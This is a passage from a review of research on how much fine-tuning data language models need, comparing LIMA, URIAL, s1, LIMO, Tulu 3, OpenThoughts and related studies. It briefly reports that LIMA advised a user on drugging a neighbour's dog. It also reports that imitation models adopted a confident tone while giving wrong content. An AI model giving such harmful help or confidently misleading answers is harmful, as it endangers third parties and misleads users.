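The test set had 300 prompts. Seventy came from another Reddit forum, and a second group of the paper's authors wrote the other 230. Each model gave one answer per prompt, and crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's. They could choose either answer or say that neither was significantly better.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred or tied | Other model preferred |
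|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% | 35% |

The paper's headline figures, in the middle column, combine LIMA's wins and ties. "Equal or preferred in 43% of cases" therefore means that annotators preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. If ties also counted for GPT-4, its figure would be 57% plus the ties.

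LIMA's 58% against Bard is especially easy to misread as a win, because it includes ties. Zhou and colleagues say that annotators typically preferred Bard, which can only be true if more than 16% of the comparisons were ties.

Still, these are striking results for 1,000 examples. The commercial products may have had millions of real user prompts to learn from, and DaVinci003 had been through RLHF, the stage that greatly improved InstructGPT. But these four models differ from LIMA in base model, data and training method, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of dataset size. The comparison with Alpaca 65B controls for more of these differences, because the researchers trained that model themselves from the same LLaMA base, using 52,000 examples. Annotators preferred LIMA more often.

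These results call for some caution. With 300 test prompts, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. Most of the test prompts were written by colleagues of the people who wrote 200 of the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues tried to keep the two groups apart but admit that they had significant contact and that the data shows some shared assumptions, which may have helped LIMA.

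The choice of annotators probably mattered less. The trends were largely the same when GPT-4 judged the answers, and it chose LIMA's answer over its own 19% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, compared with 82% agreement among crowd workers.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers on their own, rating 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 (12%) failures. Seven of the 50 prompts had no training example in a similar format. The researchers added 13 more such prompts to test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, and of the 20 answers, 9 were excellent and 4 (20%) failed. These results are encouraging, but the samples are too small to distinguish a failure rate of 12% from one of 20%. The true rate for the first set of prompts could plausibly be from about 6% to 24%.

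### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time. They used the smaller LLaMA 7B and trained it on 2,000 examples in most runs because training was less stable with 1,000, so even in this paper 1,000 wasn't the right number for every setup. They sampled five answers to each test prompt, and ChatGPT graded how helpful each one was from 1 to 6.

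- **Diversity.** A model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data scored significantly higher than one trained on wikiHow. Both sites have good answers, but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question.
- **Quality.** Filtered Stack Exchange data beat unfiltered data from the same site by half a point.
- **Quantity.** Enlarging the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

The quality result is the most convincing, because both datasets came from the same source. The diversity result is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than the variety of their prompts.

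The quantity result shows only that adding examples from a single source in a single style didn't help, though people often cite it as proof that more data doesn't help in general. A model that has learned to write like a good Stack Exchange answer may have little left to learn from another 10,000 of them, but might still gain from 10,000 examples of other kinds. The paper's own, more careful conclusion is that returns depend on the diversity of the prompts and not on quantity alone.

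The grading is also a problem because it largely tested format, which is what a small dataset should teach if the hypothesis is right. ChatGPT was instructed to give the top mark only to answers that were well organised, with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model's arithmetic or factual accuracy could have improved with more data without changing the score much.

### What a few extra examples changed

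The best evidence that fine-tuning draws out existing abilities may be how much LIMA changed when the researchers added a handful of examples.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations with several turns. The model could still hold one to some extent and refer back to earlier messages, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, 10 written from scratch and 20 edited from Stack Exchange comments, and trained a new model on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Comparing whole conversations, they judged the new model significantly better in 7 of 10 and tied in the other 3.

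Thirty dialogues are surely too few to teach a model how conversation works. It's much more likely that LLaMA had learned this in pretraining and that the dialogues made it use what it had learned. The measurement is rough, though, because the researchers graded the responses themselves and all the turns come from 10 conversations.

Formatting improved in a similar way. In preliminary experiments, the model struggled when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. The researchers added six examples with such constraints, including a product page with set headings. Afterwards the model could write a marketing plan with the sections a user had asked for, although no training example contained one. The researchers tested this on only a few prompts and published two, so this is only illustrative evidence.

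Safety is a harder case for this view. Thirteen of LIMA's training prompts asked for something harmful or offensive and were paired with full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive test prompts, including 18 of the 20 without malicious intent but only 6 of the 10 with it. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user planned to slip a drug into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended one and explained how to give it.

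Most of the published failures involve intentions that the user only implied. Thirteen examples seem to have taught LIMA how to word a refusal, but not reliably when to refuse. Zhou and colleagues also concede that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can produce a weak answer. Their other main caveat is that carefully writing and selecting such examples takes human effort that is hard to scale up.

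### How few tokens alignment changes

LIMA supports the hypothesis indirectly, by showing how little data can suffice. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for direct evidence by comparing tuned models with their base models, token by token.

One experiment measured how highly a base model ranked the tokens chosen by its tuned version. The tuned model answered a question, always using its most probable token, and at each position the base model was given the same question and the answer so far. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, over 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, including two tuned with supervised fine-tuning alone, only about 5 to 8% of tokens fell outside the top three.

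Those tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal or a warning. Words that carried facts usually ranked first in the base model too. The differences were largest near the start of an answer.

These percentages overstate what the base model can do on its own. At every position, it continues from text that the tuned model has written, so it never has to produce the right opening itself. A small share of tokens can also make a large difference, because the first word of an answer may determine whether the model helps or refuses.

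Lin and colleagues addressed part of this objection by having base models write whole answers. Their method, URIAL, does not change the weights and instead puts the same 1,011-token text before each question. The text contains general instructions and three example questions with answers in the style of a modern assistant. They tested the method on 800 ordinary prompts and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 graded the answers to the ordinary prompts on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to the harmful prompts on safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

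| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The two stronger base models, when prompted with three examples, scored higher than the versions their developers had fine-tuned. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the ability must already be in them. This result goes further than the InstructGPT results, in which GPT-3 with a good prompt still ranked below the supervised model.

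The grading may have inflated URIAL's scores, because Lin and colleagues modelled the style of their examples on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and then used those models as judges. People did agree with the GPT-based judgements in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons. But with or without URIAL, the open models remained weak at coding and mathematics, where a good style doesn't help much if the answer is wrong. Lin and colleagues say that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

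### A thousand examples of reasoning

In early 2025, two groups tested the idea on competition mathematics, where tone does not affect the score. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long chains of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the final answer.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write the reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

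Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, narrowed tens of millions of problems down to 817 that strong reasoning models often failed. They picked solutions that were well organised, explained the difficult steps and included frequent checks of the reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. AIME 2024 is a contest for strong high-school students, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

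| Experiment | Further training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | Curated set | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| s1 | Random selection | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| s1 | Selection for variety only | 1,000 | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| s1 | Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| LIMO | None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
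| LIMO | Curated set | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| LIMO | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| LIMO | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |

Scores are comparable only within one experiment. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 26.7% on AIME in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment and 16.5% in Ye and colleagues', partly because the first used one answer per problem and the second averaged over 16 random samples.

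Both curated sets brought large gains, and LIMO's beat two datasets more than a hundred times its size. But those datasets also differ from LIMO's in subject matter and solution style. s1 offers a cleaner test of quantity, because its 1,000 examples were chosen from a pool of 59,000 that all came from the same teacher. Training on the full pool brought almost no improvement over the chosen 1,000 and took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% with the full pool and 50.0% with the chosen examples is a single problem. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse with the full pool to 20 points better, so more data could still bring a sizeable benefit.

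An automatic grader found only 53.6% of the answers in s1's curated set to be correct, but the model still improved after training on them. This fits the hypothesis well, since it suggests that the model was learning to work through a problem at length, not learning mathematical facts. Muennighoff and colleagues compare this with LIMA's hypothesis, and suggest that the model already had the ability and fine-tuning activated it. They also raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without changing the weights, by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop reasoning.

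Ye and colleagues tested more directly whether the starting model matters. They trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500, while the newer Qwen2.5 model reached 57.1% and 94.8%. They attribute the gap to the better mathematical and code data in Qwen2.5's pretraining. Differences in the two models' later training could also have contributed, but it still seems right that a small dataset works only if the model already has most of the knowledge and skills it needs.

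They also tested the examples themselves, using sets of about 500 problems. Models trained on the best-written solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than models trained on the worst. Replacing easy problems with hard ones raised the AIME score by 16 points, to 51.5%. Neither comparison cleanly isolates quality, because models trained on the better solutions also wrote longer answers, and the hard problems came from past AIME contests, so they resembled the test.

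Problems from any old contest may have leaked into a model's training data, which is known as contamination. GAIR-NLP's project page, *LIMO* (2025), reports a score of 44.6% on AIME 2025, which had only just taken place. That is lower than the 57.1% on the earlier contest, but still a strong result on new problems.

A thousand examples contain far more text in reasoning datasets such as LIMO and s1 than in LIMA. According to *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), LIMO's examples average 7,126 tokens and s1's average 5,058. Each set therefore has between five and six million tokens, around seven times as many as LIMA. Most of this text came from other reasoning models, so the approach depends on a strong teacher model already existing.

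Later work suggests that the result depends on the model being fine-tuned and on the data. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, reports that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best with larger models. It also describes a revised LIMO recipe, which ranks solutions to 2,125 problems and keeps the top 800. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared LIMO's data with a lower-quality set and found that the advantage of LIMO's data shrank as models became more capable. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), reasoning kept improving as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, even when the researchers picked the examples at random. The gains from 1,000 examples still stand, but these findings are evidence against assuming that more examples wouldn't help. A model trained on 800,000 examples had already scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, well above s1, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open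 whether 1,000 examples could ever match it.

### Measuring superficiality in bits

Supporters and critics of the hypothesis often argue about different claims because the original statement doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Supporters cite results from small datasets, from methods such as LoRA that train few parameters, or from prompts like URIAL's. Critics reply that if a model already had a capability, its performance should level off after very little training, and on many tasks it doesn't.

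Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a common measure. For a task T and a target score δ, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

They write C(T_δ | θ) for the same quantity when the program may also use a model with weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The information that the model contains about the task is then the difference:

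$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis can be defined as the claim that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one, where a task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target level of performance. For example, a program that solved 90% of a set of school arithmetic problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English. A program with access to a good language model might need only a short prompt.

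The program has to include whatever adapts the model, whether that is a compressed training set, a small adapter or a prompt, so all three kinds of evidence can be measured on the same scale. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, was enough for strong performance. The LIMA dataset seems to be in the same range. Its 750,000 tokens would compress to about 94 kilobytes at a loss of one bit per token, which Thinking Machines give as typical, though text written by many different people may well need more. By comparison, the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model take up about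 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

The definition makes the hypothesis clearer but also harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how short a program must be or how well it must perform, and individual counterexamples, however numerous, can't refute a claim about "many" tasks. Their measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. LIMO's 817 examples would count only as 817 examples, even though the researchers used strong models to search through tens of millions of problems to find them, and that search may be most of a developer's cost.

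Their most important result, which complicates the original hypothesis, came from comparing two of the models before and after post-training, the stage that covers instruction tuning and what follows it. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same performance. s1 and LIMO both started from a Qwen "Instruct" model that had already been through post-training, so their thousand examples may have been enough partly because Qwen's developers had already used many more.

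## The view that breadth and volume still matter

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis mostly accept that a base model can learn an assistant's manner from a few hundred examples. But they argue that the skills an assistant also needs, such as arithmetic, programming and following exact instructions, keep improving as developers add more demonstrations of more kinds. LIMA's results came from asking people which answer they preferred, whereas the case for larger datasets rests mainly on tests with right and wrong answers.

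### Accuracy against the number of examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one skill at a time. They began with 100 examples and increased the number until the dataset ran out, training for three epochs each time. Scores followed a power law:

$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and skill. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^{1/b}, so a larger b means a flatter curve. The scores in the table are for Llama-3-8B. They are calculated from the published constants and differ somewhat from the measured scores.

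| Skill and training data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full dataset | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 36 | 48 | 62 (7,500 examples) | +35% |
| Multihop questions, which need two facts in sequence (SubQA) | 21 | 28 | 32 (2,700) | +34% |
| Programming (StarCoder Self-Align) | 33 | 36 | 40 (10,000) | +10% |
| Exact instructions (Conifer) | 46 | 56 | 64 (5,000) | +21% |
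| Exact instructions (Dolly) | 38 | 43 | 49 (15,000) | +12% |

None of these curves is flat at 1,000 examples. The maths result is the strongest evidence against the idea that a thousand are enough, because accuracy kept rising even though the GSM8K examples all come from one source and share one style. In LIMA's ablation, adding Stack Exchange answers of a single style brought no improvement, but the measure there was helpfulness as graded by ChatGPT, rather than accuracy.

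The exact form of the law is less certain. Each curve is based on only a few dataset sizes, and the maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it must flatten before then. Models trained on larger datasets also trained for longer. With three epochs and the batch sizes the team used, 100 examples gave 150 weight updates and 7,500 gave about 1,400. Some of the improvement could therefore come from longer training, and repeating a small dataset has in some cases worked better than using fresh data.

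The results also partly support careful selection. Training on 1,000 Conifer examples, which contain detailed constraints like those in the test, gave a higher score than training on 15,000 Dolly examples, which lack them. The choice of base model mattered even more. According to the fitted curves, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reaches 69% in maths with 1,000 examples, more than the 8-billion-parameter model reaches with 7,500.

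To find out what improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset. This is roughly what one would expect if models learn style faster than skill. The near-perfect correlation they report between reasoning errors and total errors is less informative, because a wrong answer to a maths problem nearly always contains faulty reasoning or faulty arithmetic.

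### When the preferred answer is wrong

The same team trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They measured how often each model was correct, then asked GPT-4o which answer was better, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

| | Maths (GSM8K) | Multihop questions |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA-trained model correct | 14.7% | 21% |
| Task-trained model correct | 46.5% | 36% |
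| Judge preferred the LIMA-trained model | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task-trained model | 0.24% | 57% |
| Neither | 14.2% | 23% |

The maths preferences sum to slightly less than 100%, so one of the published figures is probably a little off, but the pattern is far too large for this to matter. The LIMA-trained model got 85% of the maths questions wrong and still won 84% of the comparisons. If the judge saw the same answers that the team scored for accuracy, it must have preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16% of the questions.

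The judge probably preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers because of their presentation. A model trained on GSM8K examples learns to write terse sub-questions and calculations, with a row of hash signs before the final number, while the LIMA-trained model explains its answer like an assistant. On the multihop questions, however, the judge favoured the more accurate model, so preference ratings aren't always misleading.

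Preference ratings are useful evidence when raters can recognise a better answer by reading it. They often can with a short story or advice on a difficult conversation, so LIMA's results on such requests remain useful. With a maths problem, raters have to check the working, and those who don't may prefer the answer with the clearer layout. So when annotators liked LIMA's answers as much as GPT-4's, developers learned little about whether the two models could reason equally well. The judge in this experiment was a model, though, and people might have done better.

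### Cheap demonstrations from other models

By the time LIMA appeared, developers no longer needed people to write a large dataset. Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2022, starts from a small set of examples and repeatedly prompts a language model to write more like them. Stanford's Alpaca project trained LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by a stronger model, and the model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples outperformed it. Such projects often reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT.

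Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that claim with human judges in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources: about 50,000 user-shared conversations, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of this material, about 200 times the size of LIMA's training set.

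About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. LIMA's headline figures also combine wins and ties in this way. The workers' ratings soon stopped rising as the team added data, but they rose with a larger base model.

The benchmark results were much less favorable. Training on the broad collection did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and some scores fell. The team also made a narrow dataset of 6,000 short factual questions and answers by prompting ChatGPT with examples from the Natural Questions benchmark. The table gives scores on that benchmark, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

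| Model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT data | 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The narrow dataset closed more than a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one. Some of this gain probably came from the format of the answers rather than from learned facts, because the scoring required an exact match with a reference answer. The narrow examples taught the models to reply in a few words, while the broad data taught them to reply in conversational paragraphs, which probably explains some of the loss from the broad data.

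LLaMA's style became much closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before fine-tuning, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. Two separate answers from ChatGPT matched in their use of lists 83% of the time. The share of LLaMA's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after the first 20 million tokens. In one example, the imitation model explains a machine learning algorithm in the same confident format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but gets the content completely wrong.

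These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the models learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities and that fine-tuning helps it use knowledge it already has. They also warn that training a model to imitate a more knowledgeable one may teach it to guess.

But the experiment weakens the evidence that Zhou and colleagues offered for the hypothesis. Crowd workers without expert knowledge gave high ratings to models that had not improved on benchmarks, and LIMA's ratings also came from crowd workers. The experiment also counts against the view that volume alone is enough, because 150 million tokens of general conversation improved neither factual knowledge nor programming. To teach a model a particular skill, developers seem to need data that exercises it.

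### How open developers build large mixtures

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, publishes its training data and many of the experiments behind it. Its paper *Tulu 3* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on 939,344 prompts for two epochs. About 36% of the prompts are maths problems, and the rest cover programming, general conversation, knowledge, safety, exact instructions and languages other than English.

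To choose the mixture, the team built a specialised model for each skill to see how high the score could go, and then combined the datasets. Afterwards they retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with one part of the mixture removed at a time. The full mixture averaged 60.1 across all the tests.

| Part removed | Prompts in that part | Test most affected | Score before and after | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
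| WildChat, real conversations with GPT-4 | 100,000 | AlpacaEval, a model judge's preferences | 12.4 → 7.5 | 58.9 |
| Safety data | 111,000 | Safety | 93.1 → 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Synthetic problems written for varied personas | 285,000 | IFEval, checkable instructions | 72.8 → 53.6 | 58.6 |
| Maths data | 334,000 | GSM8K | 76.2 → 64.1 | 58.2 |

The changes in the average are small but probably real, since five runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 59.8 and 60.1. Each part of the data mostly improved the skill it covered. Removing the maths data, for example, barely changed the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which went from 62.1 to 62.2. This is good evidence for breadth, since someone who wants an assistant with six skills has to supply examples of all six.

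This result is weaker evidence that volume matters within a skill. Around 220,000 of the persona examples were maths problems, yet removing all the persona examples lowered the score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, only from 31.5 to 30.1. The GSM8K score rose slightly, from 76.2 to 76.8, although *Tulu 3* lists it among the scores that dropped. The remaining 114,000 maths problems seem to have produced nearly all the benefit of the full set.

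The team also trained on samples of different sizes that kept the mixture's proportions. The average score kept rising up to the full dataset, with large gains on GSM8K, but the TruthfulQA score fell as the data grew. An earlier comparison suggests that math and instruction following are easier to improve than general knowledge. Moving from the previous Tülu mixture to the new one raised the small model's score from 14.0 to 31.5 on MATH and from 42.3 to 72.8 on IFEval, but only from 61.8 to 62.1 on MMLU.

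Ai2's newer models use still more data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes separate post-training data for a "Think" model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the amounts for a 7-billion-parameter successor that uses much the same data: 2.9 million Think examples and 2.2 million Instruct examples, for two epochs each. The Think data comes to 47.6 billion tokens including the prompts, tens of thousands of times as much as LIMA's. These figures show that a capable open developer thinks this much data is worth the expense, but they are weaker evidence than an ablation, because a developer may use all the data it has without knowing whether half would have been enough.

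### Scaling up reasoning data

The reasoning experiments s1 and LIMO had suggested that about a thousand worked solutions could be enough for competition mathematics. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset, with 1.2 million examples. They chose their methods by running more than 1,000 experiments on how to select questions and generate answers, most of them with 31,600 examples.

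They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the whole dataset and also on 100,000 examples from it. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The team did not use AIME 2025 to choose its methods.

| Test | Before | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 70.6 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
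| GPQA Diamond | 23.7 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | 33.0 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

The effect of twelve times as much data depends heavily on the skill. Programming scores rose 21 points, and scores on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, rose 12. MATH500 scores rose only one point because the model could already solve most of the problems. A researcher who tested only on MATH500 would conclude that 100,000 examples were plenty and miss the large gain in programming. Adding data didn't help at all on multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard expert questions.

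Comparing successive OpenThinker models can overstate the case for volume. The project trained them on 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples, and they scored 12.7, 25.3, 38.7 and 53.3 on AIME 2025. The last step brought the largest gain with only a fifth more data, so most of that gain must have come from better questions and a better teacher model.

Guha and colleagues found little benefit from breadth. With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, they drew programming questions from the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources. The average score across all subjects was 41.3 with two sources and 36.4 with sixteen. Asking the teacher model for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as using more questions.

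This test confounds diversity with quality, because the team ranked the sources by quality first, so every source they added was worse than the ones before it. It also covers only mathematics, science and programming. A model may still need examples of many different skills even if it doesn't need varied examples of each one, since more varied programming questions are unlikely to teach it to write a condolence letter.

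A smaller experiment suggests the same. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs and got better final results with 4,300 correct solutions to different problems than with the full set of 7,500 examples. The smaller set left out both repeated problems and wrong solutions, so it's unclear which omission mattered.

### What defenders of small datasets can reply

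LIMA's defenders can accept much of this. Zhou and colleagues claimed that adding examples without adding diversity doesn't help, and the Tülu mixture adds diversity by covering new skills. Its largest gains came from data that targeted a weakness. Gudibande and colleagues' broad imitation data and the redundant persona problems also added volume but brought little improvement.

Proponents of this view can also argue that small reasoning datasets work when the starting model's earlier training already covered much of the skill, as in Ye and colleagues' comparison of an older and a newer Qwen model. Earlier post-training helps in the same way. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that after post-training, a program of less than a kilobyte can be enough to reach high performance.

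These replies don't fully explain the GSM8K curve, because those examples were uniform in source and style and the model still improved well beyond the first thousand. A natural response is that further examples made the model more reliable at arithmetic it had already learned in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they say that a model may improve its reasoning or "learn to apply it effectively". Scores could rise in either case, so collecting more curves of the same kind can't settle the dispute.

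### Eliciting a skill or teaching one

Training can elicit a skill, making a model reliably use an ability it already has, or teach one, giving it an ability it lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a gain after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning doesn't show which has happened. It rejects the assumption, which people sometimes make, that supervised fine-tuning elicits and reinforcement learning teaches. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal measure for the distinction, with proofs and toy models.

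Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining data contained the relevant material, such as mathematics. Both would be trained on the same curated sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. If fine-tuning only elicits abilities the model already has, the model pretrained on mathematics should improve quickly and level off, while the model without that pretraining should stay poor at every size. If fine-tuning teaches new ones, the model without that pretraining should keep improving on new kinds of problem and gradually catch up.

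The Tülu team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, on their full mixture of 939,344 examples. The maths model scored 86.3 on GSM8K and 56.4 on MATH, compared with 79.2 and 49.4 for the ordinary model. So even fine-tuning on that many examples did not erase the advantage from the extra pretraining. But the ordinary model had surely seen plenty of mathematics too, and the comparison uses only one dataset size.

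Guha and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started out much weaker at mathematics than their Qwen model, on the same 100,000 examples. Llama's score on MATH500 rose from 43.2 to 83.8, which cut Qwen's lead from 27 points to 5. On AIME 2025, Llama's score rose from 0.3 to 30.3, but Qwen gained slightly more and its lead grew from 8 points to 11. With enough data, the weaker model nearly caught up on easier problems but not on harder ones. In LIMO, the older Qwen model stayed far behind the newer one on both kinds of problem after training on 817 examples.

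QED-Nano compared three versions of Qwen3-4B. The base version remained weak at proofs after fine-tuning at every learning rate tested, the Instruct version improved substantially, and the Thinking version did best. This suggests that fine-tuning on a few thousand proofs can build on earlier post-training but can't replace it.

Facts allow a cleaner test than skills, because their dates can show that a model didn't see them in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote a direct question and a multihop one for each of 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. A multihop question might ask who the father of a chart-topping singer is. The researchers compared the base model with a version already fine-tuned on multihop reasoning, giving each the news either by fine-tuning on the direct questions or by putting it in the prompt.

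| Multihop questions answered correctly | Base model | Model already trained to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving the news | 12% | 27% |
| After fine-tuning on the news | 37% | 55% |
| With the news in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

Fine-tuning taught both models something new, since they could use the events to answer questions they hadn't trained on. The researchers also conclude that reasoning practice made the model better at absorbing new facts, but the table only partly supports this. Fine-tuning on the news added 25 points for the base model and 28 for the model with reasoning practice, which is practically the same with only 100 questions. Reasoning practice made a much larger difference when the news was in the prompt, where the gains were 22 and 44 points.

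Ai2's open models would suit the direct experiment on skills well. Late in the pretraining of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, Ai2 added about 100 billion tokens of selected data with more maths, science and code, and the average maths score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Fine-tuning the versions from before and after that stage on identical datasets of increasing size would isolate the effect of pretraining much better than comparing Qwen with Llama. Even the earlier version has seen some maths, so a gain from a small dataset could still be elicitation. But if the earlier version needed 100,000 examples to match what the later version learned from 1,000, that would give a rough estimate of how much fine-tuning data it takes to make up for the missing pretraining.

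## The view that imitation is only a first stage

Some researchers accept supervised fine-tuning as a way to get a model started but doubt that copying answers can take it far enough, however many answers there are. They argue that a model trained only on other people's answers copes badly with new situations, and that it loses more of its earlier abilities than a model that learns from its own attempts. RLHF's gain over SFT in the InstructGPT experiment fits this view but is only weak evidence for it, because the RLHF model also learned from human rankings.

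### Compounding errors

The argument is older than chatbots and comes from robotics, where imitation learning means training a controller to copy an expert's actions. The controller learns from situations the expert encountered, but its own actions can lead it into different ones. For example, recordings of a careful driver rarely show a car halfway off the road.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing at most 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step, measured in situations the expert reaches. Then

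$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost, π the learner and π* the expert. The square appears because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and also leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil.

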